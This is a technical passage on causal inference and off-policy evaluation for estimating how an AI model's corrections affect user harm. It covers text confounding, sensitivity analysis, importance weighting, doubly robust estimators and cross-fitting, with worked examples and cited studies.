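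Zhang and Cai propose adjusting for a small set of words. They check whether the set is too small by comparing the errors of two models that use it, one predicting treatment and the other predicting the outcome. If the errors are related, the set is missing something. An insufficient set can still pass this test, and the test suits continuous outcomes better than yes-or-no outcomes such as harm.

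Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, deal with a case in which overlap seems impossible. To find out whether polite emails get faster replies, an analyst has to adjust for the topic and the quality of the writing. Those are in the text, but the text also shows whether the email is polite, so the propensity given the whole text is always 0 or 1. Gui and Veitch call this violation apparent because the words that reveal the treatment need not be the ones that confound it. Their method has three steps:

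1. Train a language model to predict the outcome from the text twice, once as if the email were polite and once as if it were rude.
2. Set the text aside and estimate the propensity from these two predictions alone.
3. Combine the predictions and the propensity in a doubly robust estimator.

A phrase that marks an email as polite but is otherwise unrelated to reply times does not change the two predictions, so the adjustment does not include it.

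Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon music reviews with simulated outcomes, for which the true effect was either 0 or 1. Across eight settings, its average error ranged from 0.002 to 0.114, compared with 0.076 to 0.563 for a simpler method that used only the outcome predictions. The new method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 57% to 87% of runs, compared with at most 2% for the simpler method, but still overstated certainty. Gui and Veitch also analysed real complaints to a US consumer finance regulator. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely than others to get a response within 15 days, but after adjustment, politeness raised the chance by an estimated 20 points.

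In a chat log, adjusting only for text from before the correction avoids the apparent violation, but the same principle still helps in choosing what to adjust for. If the assistant corrects people more often when they use British spelling, and spelling has nothing to do with harm, then adjusting for spelling worsens overlap and removes no bias. But when harmful outcomes are rare, a model trained to predict them may miss a real confounder and discard it along with the spelling.

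### Text from after the intervention

The analysis should not adjust for anything the user writes after a correction, because the correction may have caused it. Suppose that in high-risk conversations 40% of corrected users reply that they will wait and see their doctor, compared with 20% of uncorrected users. None of the users who say this come to harm, but half of the others do. The rate of harm is then 30% with correction and 40% without, as in the constructed example. But an analyst who compares corrected and uncorrected users with the same reply will find a harm rate of 0% in both groups among those who say they will wait, and 50% in both groups among the rest. Corrections will appear to have no effect, because they work by changing users' minds and the analyst has adjusted for that change.

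Using later turns can also create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose that 40% of high-risk users are determined to stop their medicine, that corrections change nobody's mind, and that half of the determined users close the window when corrected. If the analyst keeps only conversations that continue after the assistant's reply, 25% of the remaining corrected users are determined, compared with 40% of the uncorrected ones, so correction seems to reduce harm by 15 percentage points.

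An analyst can easily adjust for information from after the assistant's reply by accident. Conversation length, overall topic, satisfaction scores and machine-written summaries usually draw on later turns, and so does a risk label if the person who assigned it read the whole transcript. To be safe, the analyst should compute every adjustment variable from a transcript that stops just before the reply.

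### Counsellors at Crisis Text Line

*Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) deals with similar problems in human conversations. It uses data from Crisis Text Line, a service whose volunteer counsellors exchange text messages with people in distress, and covers the first 80 conversations of each of 4,861 counsellors. The two outcomes were the texter's rating and whether the counsellor brought the conversation to a proper close. Texters rated 29% of conversations, and 87% of those ratings were positive. Counsellors properly closed 72% of conversations, and in the rest the texter stopped responding.

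Earlier research had found that counsellors wrote more positively in successful conversations. But counsellors react to the texter, and it is easier to be cheerful with someone who is easy to help. In an extreme case, counsellors say "you're welcome" after texters thank them, so the phrase would correlate with good outcomes even if it helped nobody. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked what would change if the service gave a conversation to a counsellor with different habits, rather than trying to estimate the effect of what a counsellor says in it.

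To separate counsellors' habits from their reactions to particular texters, they measured each counsellor's behaviour in half of the conversations and the outcomes in the other half, since a friendly texter in one conversation can't make the counsellor sound positive in another.

Some counsellors may have got easier texters, because counsellors choose their own shifts and texters differ by time of day. Suicidal thoughts came up in 28% of conversations in the morning and 22% in the afternoon. Within a shift, however, the service assigned texters to counsellors more or less at random, so Zhang and colleagues compared counsellors who worked on the same weekday, in the same six-hour block and in the same three months. They knew how the service assigned texters and had the shift in the data, so they did not need to measure every difference between texters.

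These steps removed several apparent effects. Conversations that closed properly averaged 28.4 messages, compared with 20.0 for the rest, largely because conversations end early when the texter abandons them. The link between a counsellor's usual conversation length and closure became much weaker once the two were measured in different conversations, and was no longer significant within shifts. Positive language also mostly reflected the texter and the circumstances. Counsellors who wrote longer messages or echoed the texter's wording more closely still got better ratings.

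The remaining effects were modest. A model used counsellors' habits in their first 40 conversations to predict which of two counsellors on the same shift would later get better ratings. It was right 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 53.1% for a model that used past ratings. Its accuracy for closure was only 50.8%. Zhang and colleagues then simulated giving all of a shift's conversations to the quarter of counsellors predicted to do best. Ratings improved in 74% of the 55 shifts they could study, but closure did not improve significantly.

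The assignment was not perfectly random, since the service prioritizes clear cases of suicidal thoughts and experienced counsellors may take several conversations at once. The results also don't show that counsellors should write more, because long messages may be a sign of eloquence, and telling counsellors to write longer messages would not make them more eloquent.

An AI company could copy the design by treating model versions as counsellors, if it assigned users to versions at random within each period. It would need many versions, because with only three or four, any difference in outcomes could come from something other than how often each version corrects people.

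### How strong an unlogged confounder would have to be

When the log may lack a confounder, the analyst can still calculate how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. Suppose that the log doesn't show whether users have already begun to skip doses. Let $\delta$ be the share of corrected users with this trait minus the share of uncorrected users with it, and let $\gamma$ be the amount by which the trait raises the rate of harm, with or without a correction. If nothing else is missing, the comparison gives on average

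$$\hat\tau = \tau + \gamma\delta.$$

The formula gives the right answer for the risk mark in the constructed example. High-risk conversations are 87.3 percentage points more common among corrected users than among uncorrected users, and without correction, high risk raises the rate of harm by 38 points, from 2% to 40%. The product is 33.2 points, which equals the difference that confounding caused in the raw comparison.

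Suppose that, within the high-risk conversations, an unlogged trait is 25 points more common among corrected users and raises the rate of harm by 40 points. This would shift the estimate by 10 points, as much as the true effect. For instance, 45% of corrected and 20% of uncorrected users might have the trait, and the harm rate without correction might be 72% with the trait and 32% without it. Correction would still lower each of these rates by 10 points, but the logged harm rate would be 40% in both groups. If the trait were instead 25 points less common among corrected users, a correction with no effect would appear to lower harm by 10 points. This second case is the greater concern for a company that wants to show that its safeguards work.

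The formula handles one trait with a constant effect. The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, allows any number of unlogged traits with any effects on the outcome. It limits only how far they can change the odds of an intervention. If $e(x,u)$ is the propensity given both the logged context $x$ and the unlogged traits $u$, the model assumes that

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \le \frac{e(x,u)/(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)/(1-e(x))} \le \Lambda.$$

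With $\Lambda = 1$, nothing missing from the log affects the decision. Larger values give a range of possible effects. In the high-risk conversations of the original example, 30% of corrected and 40% of uncorrected users come to harm. If $\Lambda$ is 4/3, between 22.5% and 40% of the uncorrected users would have come to harm if the assistant had corrected them. Without correction, between 30% and 53.3% of the corrected users would have come to harm. Over both groups together, the effect of correction on the harm rate lies between a fall of 18.7 percentage points and no change. With $\Lambda = 1.2$, it lies between falls of 15.6 and 3.9 points. Sampling error would widen both ranges.

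The estimate therefore stops supporting a benefit at $\Lambda = 4/3$, where unlogged information can move a 20% chance of correction to as little as 16% or as much as 25%. This shift is small, but it is enough only in the worst case, in which the missing information is as closely related to harm as the assumption permits. The trait in the previous example also shifted the estimate by 10 points, but it changes the odds of correction by a factor of up to 2.25.

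In most fields, choosing $\Lambda$ is largely guesswork. An AI company can test part of that guess by regenerating replies to logged messages with different system prompts or memory notes. If the assistant's rate of correction stays between 18% and 22% under every addition that users could plausibly have had, $\Lambda$ is about 1.14 and correction still lowers harm by at least 5.7 points. The method fails if the log omits the score of a classifier that always triggers a warning above some threshold, because the missing score moves the propensity from 0 to 1 and no finite $\Lambda$ allows for that. Even with the score in the log, the only comparable users are those just above and just below the threshold.

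## Importance weighting

If there were only two types of conversation, an analyst could compare corrected and uncorrected users within each type. Most real contexts occur only once, so they can't be compared this way. Importance weighting instead uses one number from each context, the propensity, which is the probability that the assistant would act as it did. A conversation in which the assistant did something unlikely gets a large weight, because it represents many similar conversations in which the assistant did something else.

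### The inverse propensity estimator

To estimate the rate of harm if the assistant always corrected the user, divide each corrected user's outcome by the propensity:

$$\hat\mu_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{A_i Y_i}{e(X_i)}.$$

Uncorrected conversations have $A_i=0$, so they add nothing to the sum but still count towards $n$. This estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many logs made under the same policy equals the true rate. Consider all conversations with context $x$. The assistant corrects a share $e(x)$ of them, and dividing by $e(x)$ cancels that share:

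$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{AY}{e(x)}\,\Big|\,X=x\right]=\frac{e(x)\,\mathbb{E}[Y(1)\mid A=1,X=x]}{e(x)}=\mathbb{E}[Y(1)\mid X=x].$$

The last step relies on unconfoundedness, and the division requires a propensity above zero. Averaging over all contexts gives $\mathbb{E}[Y(1)]$. Replacing $A$ with $1-A$ and $e$ with $1-e$ gives the rate of harm if the assistant never corrected anyone.

In the constructed example, each corrected high-risk conversation gets a weight of 1/0.20 = 5, and each corrected routine one a weight of 1/0.001 = 1,000:

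| Conversations | Expected number | Weight | Harmful outcomes | Weighted harmful outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected, high-risk | 1,000 | 5 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Corrected, routine | 95 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 950 |
| Not corrected, high-risk | 4,000 | 1.25 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Not corrected, routine | 94,905 | 1.001 | 1,898.1 | 1,900 |

After weighting, the corrected conversations represent 2,450 harmful outcomes per 100,000, and the uncorrected ones 3,900. The estimated effect is a fall of 1.45 percentage points, which equals the true average effect. The estimate from the raw comparison was a rise of 24 points.

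This is only the expected value, and a single log can be far off, since one more harmful outcome among the 95 corrected routine users would raise the estimate by a full point. Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, show that the estimator's variance grows with the square of the weights. The effective sample size measures how much precision the weights cost. It is the number of equally weighted conversations that would give about the same precision:

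$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For the 1,095 corrected conversations, the effective sample size is $100{,}000^2/95{,}025{,}000$, or about 105. The 95 routine conversations alone would give 95, so the 1,000 high-risk ones add only about ten. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) follows the statistician Art Owen's advice to reject an estimate if the effective sample size is below 1% of the log. The paper counts every record in the log, including those with zero weight. In this example, 105 out of 100,000 is about 0.1%, well below the threshold.

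Always correcting is just one policy that a company might consider. Predicting how a target policy $\pi$ would perform from data gathered under a logging policy $\pi_0$ is called off-policy evaluation, and the general estimator is

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iY_i.$$

Here $w_i$ is the importance weight, the target policy's probability of the logged action divided by the logging policy's probability of it. The logging policy must have had some chance of taking every action that the target policy would take, but it need not cover every possible action. If the target policy corrects all high-risk users and treats routine users as before, corrected high-risk conversations get a weight of 5, uncorrected ones a weight of 0, and all routine conversations a weight of 1. The estimated rate of harm is 3.4%, compared with 3.8% in the log, which matches the fall of 0.4 points calculated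 earlier. The effective sample size is 83,333, but most of that comes from routine conversations that the new policy would leave unchanged. The evidence about the change itself comes from the high-risk conversations, including 1,000 with a correction.

### Dividing by the total weight

The weights average 1 over many logs but rarely in any particular log. Suppose that a log happens to contain 110 corrected routine conversations instead of 95, and that 1% of them end in harm. The weights of the corrected conversations then add up to 115,000, although the log has only 100,000 conversations. Under universal correction, the estimator puts the rate of harm at 2.6% and the share of users who avoid harm at 112.4%. The self-normalized estimator prevents such results by dividing by the total weight instead of by $n$:

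$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}(\pi)=\frac{\sum_i w_iY_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Self-normalized importance weighting gives 2.3% and 97.7%. It has a small bias that shrinks as the log grows, but its estimate always stays within the range of the observed outcomes and usually varies less from log to log. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) also favors it over clipping, which caps large weights, because it doesn't require choosing a cap.

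Self-normalization doesn't always reduce the error. Here its estimate of harm is slightly further from the true 2.45% than the original estimate. Most of the 15 extra conversations ended without harm, so they added nothing to the original sum but increased the total weight. In simulations for *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), self-normalization reduced the error in some settings with very large weights, made little difference in others, and sometimes increased it slightly.

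Self-normalization can also hide a lack of overlap. If the assistant had never corrected a routine user, the corrected conversations would have a total weight of 5,000. The original estimator would put the rate of harm under universal correction at 1.5%, as if no routine user could be harmed. The self-normalized estimator would put it at 30%, as if every user were high-risk. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes the same failure in recommendation systems. Checking the average weight would reveal the problem, since it would be 0.05 instead of 1.

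### Recorded and fitted propensities

The best source of propensities is the system that made the decision. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015), which develops a way to learn better policies from logs, has the system save the probability of each action as it acts. An assistant can do this if a separate component decides at random whether to intervene. It is harder if the model intervenes by writing a correction, because the propensity is then the total probability of all replies that contain a correction, and the model only computes a probability for each next word.

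A company that sets the probabilities itself can choose them to make later estimates more accurate. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which the target policy chooses among only the ten best actions. Many estimates were far too high or too low when the logged system had chosen all actions equally often, especially if the log was small.

If nobody saved the probabilities, an analyst can train a classifier to predict from the context whether the assistant intervened. Its predictions should be calibrated, meaning that 20% of the conversations with a predicted propensity of 20% contain an intervention. *Calibrated and Conformal Propensity Scores for Causal Effect Estimation* (Deshpande and Kuleshov, 2023) proves that unbiased weighting requires calibration. Calibration is not enough, however, because a classifier that assigns every conversation the overall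 correction rate of 1.095% is perfectly calibrated, but it weights all corrected users equally and reproduces the misleading harm rate of 27.5%.

Van der Laan, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stabilized Inverse Probability Weighting via Isotonic Calibration* that the usual measure of calibration also gives too little weight to errors in small propensities, which matter most here, because it squares the difference between predicted and actual rates. Suppose a classifier's propensities are 0.1 percentage points too high for both types of conversation, at 20.1% for high-risk ones and 0.2% for routine ones. The usual measure treats these errors as equal. But the high-risk weight barely changes, from 5 to 4.98, while the routine weight falls from 1,000 to 500, and the estimated benefit of correction grows from 1.45 to 1.94 points. Van der Laan and colleagues instead divide the actual propensity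 by the predicted one and square the result's distance from 1, which makes the routine error about 10,000 times as large as the high-risk one.

They also propose isotonic calibration as a repair. It sorts conversations by predicted propensity and merges neighbouring groups until the observed rate of intervention never falls as the prediction rises. Each intervention then gets a weight equal to the size of its group divided by the number of interventions in it. In the log with 110 corrected routine conversations, each would get a weight of 95,000/110, or about 864, so together they would represent 95,000 conversations again. The estimated rate of harm would be 2.45%. The repair removes some chance errors that remain even when the analyst knows the true propensities, but it can't correct for a confounder that is missing from the context.

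*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) estimated propensities from the log of an AI health coach. It reduced each reply to two choices: which tool the coach used, if any, and whether the reply was concise or detailed. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 5 percentage points for style and 16 for tools. Such errors might be tolerable for a common action, but even an average error of 1 point could make the weights useless for an action with a propensity of 0.1%.

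The best-scoring policy, which always used a tool, scored 0.304 on a combined measure of satisfaction, tool success and engagement (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.524). The policy that never used a tool scored 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198). The intervals overlap, and all the data came from seven students, so the study shows how to do such an analysis but can't establish which policy is better.

### Regenerating the reply

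A company that still has the model can measure the propensity directly. It gives the model the same input many times and counts how often the reply contains an intervention. If the true propensity is $p$ and the company generates $m$ replies, the typical relative error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{mp}}.$$

For a high-risk conversation, sampling 400 replies gives a propensity estimate with an error of 10%. For a routine conversation, 10,000 replies contain only about 10 corrections, so the error is near 32%, and reducing it to 10% would take about 100,000 replies. Estimating the result of always correcting requires fewer replies overall because it needs propensities only for corrected conversations. Sampling 10,000 replies for each of the 95 corrected routine conversations still requires 950,000 replies.

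Small counts also bias the weights upward. If the true weight is 1,000, five corrections in 10,000 replies give a weight of 2,000 and fifteen give 667, which average 1,333. When about 10 corrections are expected, weights calculated this way are on average 13% too large. One solution is to generate replies until the tenth correction and divide the number of replies by ten. This estimate averages exactly $1/p$ and requires about the same number of replies, although each weight still has an error of about 32%.

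Labelling the new replies can cause a larger error. The classifier in the earlier example found 90% of corrections and wrongly flagged 0.5% of other replies. Among 10,000 regenerated replies, it would flag about 9 real corrections and 50 false ones. The estimated propensity would be 0.59% instead of 0.1%, so the weight would be 170 instead of 1,000. People would therefore have to check the flagged replies.

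More efficient methods may eventually make small propensities easier to estimate. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that plain sampling works well only if the behaviour's probability is greater than about one divided by the number of samples. The paper looks for alternatives in a simpler setting, where the behaviour is a single token (a word or part of one) and the randomness comes from the input. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for producing realistic examples of a model's rare behaviours. A sampler that produces corrections more often than the assistant does could reduce the number of samples needed, but the analyst would have to adjust for the higher rate to recover the propensity.

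Researchers can't regenerate responses if the company has retired the model. Regeneration is unreliable if the log lacks part of the input, such as the system prompt or notes from earlier chats, or if web pages that the model consulted have changed. It also doesn't help when a classifier triggers a warning at a fixed threshold, because every rerun gives the same result.

### Whole replies as actions

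Weighting could in principle use the exact text of each reply instead of a yes-or-no label, dividing the text's probability under the new model by its probability under the old one. But almost every long reply is unique, and small differences between the models multiply from word to word. If the new model gives each word of a 300-word reply 2% less probability than the old one did, the weight of the whole reply is $0.98^{300}$, or about 0.002. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) shows that weights near zero are typical. Because the weights must average 1 in expectation, a few replies must have enormous weights, and a log of ordinary size may contain none of them.

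In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. They used the replies of one version of Llama 3.3 to estimate the quality of four alternatives. For a larger model, a different system prompt and a deliberately unhelpful assistant, the effective sample size was between 0.4% and 0.7% of the log. For an identical copy of the original model, it was 26% when it should have been 100%. They attribute the shortfall to problems in recomputing the probability of an existing text, including differences in how software splits it into tokens and randomness in the hosting service. A company that wants to weight by probabilities should therefore save them when the model writes the reply.

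Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80% for every alternative, but the estimates still ranked pairs of models correctly only 47% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The original model had rarely written the kinds of reply that the alternatives typically write, and smoothing can't add those replies to the log. Effective sample size measures how evenly the weight is spread across the logged records, so it can be high even when the log has few examples of what a new model would write.

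Reducing each reply to "corrected" or "did not correct" makes overlap far more likely. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (2022) develops the general idea of weighting by an action's features instead of the action itself. This gives the right answer if the action affects the outcome only through those features. Shimizu and Forastiere (2023) call that assumption unrealistic in *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces*.

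For interventions, the assumption matters less if the new policy changes only how often the assistant corrects people and not how it words its replies. The probability of a particular correction is then the propensity times the probability of that wording, given that there is a correction. The second factor is the same under both policies and cancels in the weight:

$$\frac{\pi(\text{text}\mid x)}{\pi_0(\text{text}\mid x)}=\frac{\pi(A=1\mid x)}{\pi_0(A=1\mid x)}.$$

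The yes-or-no label is enough in this case. It gives the wrong answer if the wording of corrections also changes, as in the earlier example of a new model that only corrects bluntly. Weighting by the label alone predicts a harm rate of 30% among high-risk users. Labelling blunt corrections separately gives the correct rate of 40%, but the estimate then rests on 500 conversations instead of 1,000. Even a finer label may not capture what made a reply effective, because of the feature bundling that Fresh and Shin describe.

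Xiang and colleagues compare replies using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so they don't have to choose labels. They give more weight to old replies that resemble what the new model writes, then use the weighted replies to correct the scores of AI judges. When they estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4's replies to those of other models, their average error was 4.9 percentage points, compared with 41 points for ordinary importance weighting with weights from a classifier. The method assumes that the judges make similar errors on similar replies. This assumption could fail for corrections, since "it is safe to stop" and "it is not safe to stop" may have similar embeddings. So far the method handles only single exchanges.

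### Tutoring logs and logged human feedback

In *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) used importance weighting to find better ways of assigning exercises. They had four sets of records from tutoring software, the largest with almost three million answers from 100,000 users of Pix, a French platform for digital skills. They represented each exercise by its difficulty instead of treating it as a separate action. The reward was zero for a wrong answer and increased with difficulty for a right one.

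Nobody had recorded the propensities, so they fitted a separate model of how the software assigned difficulty in each round. This showed that weighting could not work in some rounds. They excluded the first round because Pix gave everyone the same exercise, and three rounds from another data set because the model fitted them very badly.

They partly checked the estimators by applying them to the policy that Pix used in its last round, which had a reference value of 1.981. The inverse propensity estimate was 1.781, about 10% too low, and the self-normalized estimate was 2.171, about 10% too high. The first divided by the second is the average weight, which was 0.82 instead of 1. Pix had assigned much easier exercises in early rounds, so those records had small weights. They still counted fully towards $n$, which lowered the inverse propensity estimate, while the self-normalized estimate relied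 mainly on later rounds with higher rewards.

There was no such reference for new policies. The best one for Pix had an estimated reward 39% higher than the existing policy's on students whose data had not been used to fit it, and the estimators agreed that it was an improvement. But most of the estimators used the same fitted propensities, so they could share the errors in those propensities, and nobody tried the policy on live students. The measure of each student's ability also drew on all of that student's answers, including later ones, which raises the same concern as adjusting for text written after an intervention. The reward measures success on difficult exercises, not how much students learn.

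Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, asked whether rankings of one model's replies can be used to evaluate another model. Their language-model test used 500 prompts with seven existing replies each. They calculated the logging probabilities of these replies with Phi3, then evaluated policies that moved step by step towards a different model, Llama3. Because each prompt had only seven possible replies, they could measure how far each estimate was from the policy's true value.

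Inverse propensity weighting of ranked lists had the largest errors at every list length. Weighting that ignored the order in which the model had listed the replies did much better, and was the most accurate method for lists of more than two. Three replies out of seven can form 210 ordered lists but only 35 unordered sets, so each set has a higher probability and the weights are less extreme. Ignoring the order was safe because the study's model of human preferences assumes that the order doesn't affect how people rank the replies. The test could not measure how well the method handles replies outside the seven, which a new model would usually write.

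## Doubly robust estimators

Importance weighting relies entirely on the propensities. Another approach is to fit an outcome model, which predicts the outcome from the context and the action, and use its predictions for outcomes missing from the log. A doubly robust estimator combines an outcome model with weights and is correct on average if either the model or the weights are correct.

### The outcome model alone

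Let $\hat m(x,a)$ be the predicted rate of harm in context $x$ after action $a$. To estimate the rate of harm if the assistant always corrected the user, the analyst predicts every conversation's outcome as if it contained a correction, then averages the predictions:

$$\hat\mu_1^{\text{model}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat m(X_i,1).$$

In the constructed example, a model with a separate harm rate for each combination of risk level and correction predicts an overall harm rate of 2.45% if every conversation gets a correction and 3.9% if none does. Both are right, but a model of real conversations has to make assumptions about what different contexts have in common.

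Suppose the analyst fits an ordinary linear regression that includes the risk mark but assumes that correction lowers harm by the same number of points for everyone. The regression estimates a fall of 9.05 points, although the true average is 1.45. The estimate is too high because most of the log's information about corrections comes from high-risk conversations, where the fall is 10 points, and the regression applies nearly the same figure to the 95,000 routine ones. It also predicts an impossible harm rate of −7% for routine users after a correction.

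Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) explain in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* that this weakness arises because analysts usually fit such models without considering the policy they want to evaluate. The model may therefore be accurate where the log has plenty of data and inaccurate where the new policy would act differently.

### Adding the weighted residual

The log itself contains evidence against the regression, since about 1% of the corrected routine users came to harm, not −7%. The doubly robust estimator uses these residuals, the differences between actual and predicted outcomes. It weights them by the inverse propensity and adds them to the predictions:

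$$\hat\mu_1^{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat m(X_i,1)+\frac{A_i}{\hat e(X_i)}\bigl(Y_i-\hat m(X_i,1)\bigr)\right].$$

Here $\hat e$ is the estimated or recorded propensity. Under universal correction, the regression's average prediction is −5.15%. Its residuals average +8.04 points for corrected routine users and −0.76 points for corrected high-risk ones. The weighted residuals average +7.60 points over the whole log, and adding this to the average prediction gives the correct 2.45%.

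For a target policy $\pi$ that may itself be random, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, use the same construction with the importance weights $w_i$:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a\mid X_i)\,\hat m(X_i,a)+w_i\bigl(Y_i-\hat m(X_i,A_i)\bigr)\right].$$

If the outcome model predicts zero for everyone, this becomes plain importance weighting.

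### Why one correct part is enough

Treat $\hat m$ and $\hat e$ as fixed, and let $m(x,1)$ be the true rate of harm after a correction in context $x$. The assistant corrects a share $e(x)$ of these conversations, so the average term of the estimator is

$$\hat m(x,1)+\frac{e(x)}{\hat e(x)}\bigl[m(x,1)-\hat m(x,1)\bigr].$$

Subtracting the true rate leaves the bias:

$$\text{bias}(x)=\bigl[\hat m(x,1)-m(x,1)\bigr]\left[1-\frac{e(x)}{\hat e(x)}\right].$$

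One bracket contains the outcome model's error, and the other contains the relative error of the propensity. If either error is zero, the product is zero. Dudík and colleagues prove that the overall bias is the average of this product over all contexts.

In the constructed example, an outcome model that ignores risk predicts harm for 27.5% of corrected users and 3.5% of uncorrected ones. Propensities that ignore risk are 1.095% for everyone. The expected results are these:

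| Outcome model | Propensities | Harm if always corrected | Harm if never corrected | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses risk | Use risk | 2.45% | 3.90% | Fall of 1.45 points |
| Uses risk | Ignore risk | 2.45% | 3.90% | Fall of 1.45 points |
| Ignores risk | Use risk | 2.45% | 3.90% | Fall of 1.45 points |
| Ignores risk | Ignore risk | 27.5% | 3.5% | Rise of 24 points |

When only the outcome model uses risk, its residuals average zero within each type of conversation, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate. When only the propensities use risk, the predicted 27.5% is far too high, but the weighted residuals average about −25 points and lower the estimate to 2.45%. When both ignore risk, every conversation used in the correction has the same weight, so the positive residuals of high-risk users cancel the negative ones of routine users and the estimator returns the raw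 comparison.

An analyst would get the same wrong answer if the log lacked the risk mark. The outcome model and the propensity model rely on the same recorded context, so a missing confounder usually biases both. Both can also be biased when the analyst fits them to a single numerical summary of the text that leaves out something important.

In practice both models are somewhat wrong, and the bias depends on the product of their errors. Suppose again that the estimated propensity of routine users is 0.2% instead of 0.1%, and that the outcome model predicts harm after a correction for 1.2% of them instead of 1%. If everything else is right, the doubly robust estimate is off by about 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for the outcome model alone and almost 0.5 for weighting alone.

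Propensities that are too low cause larger errors. If the estimate for routine users is 0.02%, the second bracket is −4, and the doubly robust estimate is off by 0.76 points, four times the error of the outcome model alone. Adding weights to a decent outcome model can therefore make the estimate worse.

The combination can also make estimates more precise, because the large weights multiply residuals instead of whole outcomes. Suppose an analyst who knows the true propensities estimates the share of users who avoid harm under universal correction. Inverse propensity weighting has a standard error, a measure of how much an estimate varies from log to log, of 9.7 percentage points. Adding a correct outcome model reduces it to 0.97 points. If the analyst counts harmful outcomes instead, the model reduces the standard error only from 0.98 to 0.97 points, because subtracting a prediction of 1%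 barely changes outcomes that are nearly all zero. The remaining error is the same in both cases because corrections are so rare that the residuals still get a weight of 1,000.

Dudík and colleagues tested the estimators on nine classification data sets with known answers. For each example, they revealed the result for one randomly chosen label, then used these results to estimate a trained classifier's error rate. Over 500 repetitions, the outcome model alone had by far the largest bias, because it fitted a linear model to a nonlinear pattern. Weighting and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, but the doubly robust estimator had smaller errors than weighting. But every label had the same known probability of being chosen, so overlap was far better than it is for most assistant interventions.

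### Cross-fitting

The derivation assumed that the outcome model and the propensities did not depend on the conversations used for the estimate. Fitting them on those same conversations breaks this assumption. In the extreme case, a flexible outcome model memorizes the outcome of every corrected conversation. All the residuals are then zero, so the doubly robust estimate equals the outcome model's estimate, however badly that model predicts outcomes for the other conversations.

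Cross-fitting avoids this by fitting on one part of the data and estimating on another:

1. Divide the log at random into, say, five parts.
2. Set one part aside, and fit the outcome model and the propensities on the other four.
3. Use these fitted models to calculate the estimator's terms for the conversations set aside.
4. Repeat this for each part, then average the terms from all five.

Every conversation contributes to the estimate, but only through models fitted without its outcome. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) popularized the method and includes a simulation in which this kind of splitting eliminated the bias from overfitting.

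Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, compared estimators in a simulation based on records of 9,915 households. The treatment was eligibility for a 401(k) pension plan, and its true effect on household savings was about $6,889:

| Estimator | Average bias | 95% intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust, cross-fitted | $47 | 94.5% |
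| Doubly robust, not cross-fitted | $142 | 91.1% |
| Outcome model alone, cross-fitted | $595 | 83.4% |
| Weighting alone, cross-fitted | $756 | 85.1% |

The comparison even favours the outcome model and weighting, because their intervals used the true spread of the estimates, which a real analyst would not know.

Cross-fitting doesn't make up for poor models. A common benchmark is that each model's error should shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$ as the log grows. The product of the two errors then shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, the rate for sampling error, so an analyst with a large log can calculate confidence intervals as if both models were known.

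All of a user's conversations should go into the same part. Otherwise, a model trained on one conversation could use that user's reactions to predict another. Ahrens and colleagues recommend repeating the random split several times and reporting the median estimate, since a large spread between splits is a warning sign. Rare interventions make a large spread likely. With five parts, a model of corrected routine users in the constructed example would be trained on about 76 conversations, and nearly half the time none of them would end in harm.

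### Text features and language models as predictors

The most direct way to build an outcome model for conversations is to turn the text before the assistant's decision into numbers and fit a regression on them. The choice of regression method can change the estimate a great deal. Ahrens and colleagues reanalysed 258,352 tasks posted on Amazon's online labour market to test whether higher pay gets a task filled sooner. They used a language model to turn the task descriptions into numbers, then adjusted for these with a cross-fitted estimator related to the doubly robust one. Across twelve prediction methods, the estimates ranged from a 3.9% shorter wait for each 1% of extra pay to a 2.1% longer one.

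The held-out predictions from cross-fitting helped to choose among the models. Three versions of boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, explained about 85% of the variation in waiting time and gave estimates of the reduction between 0.04% and 0.06%. The neural networks explained less than 4%, and their estimates were erratic. Analysts of chat logs can make the same check, but they need a measure suited to rare outcomes. In the constructed example, a model that predicts no harm for anyone is right 96% of the time but is useless for adjustment.

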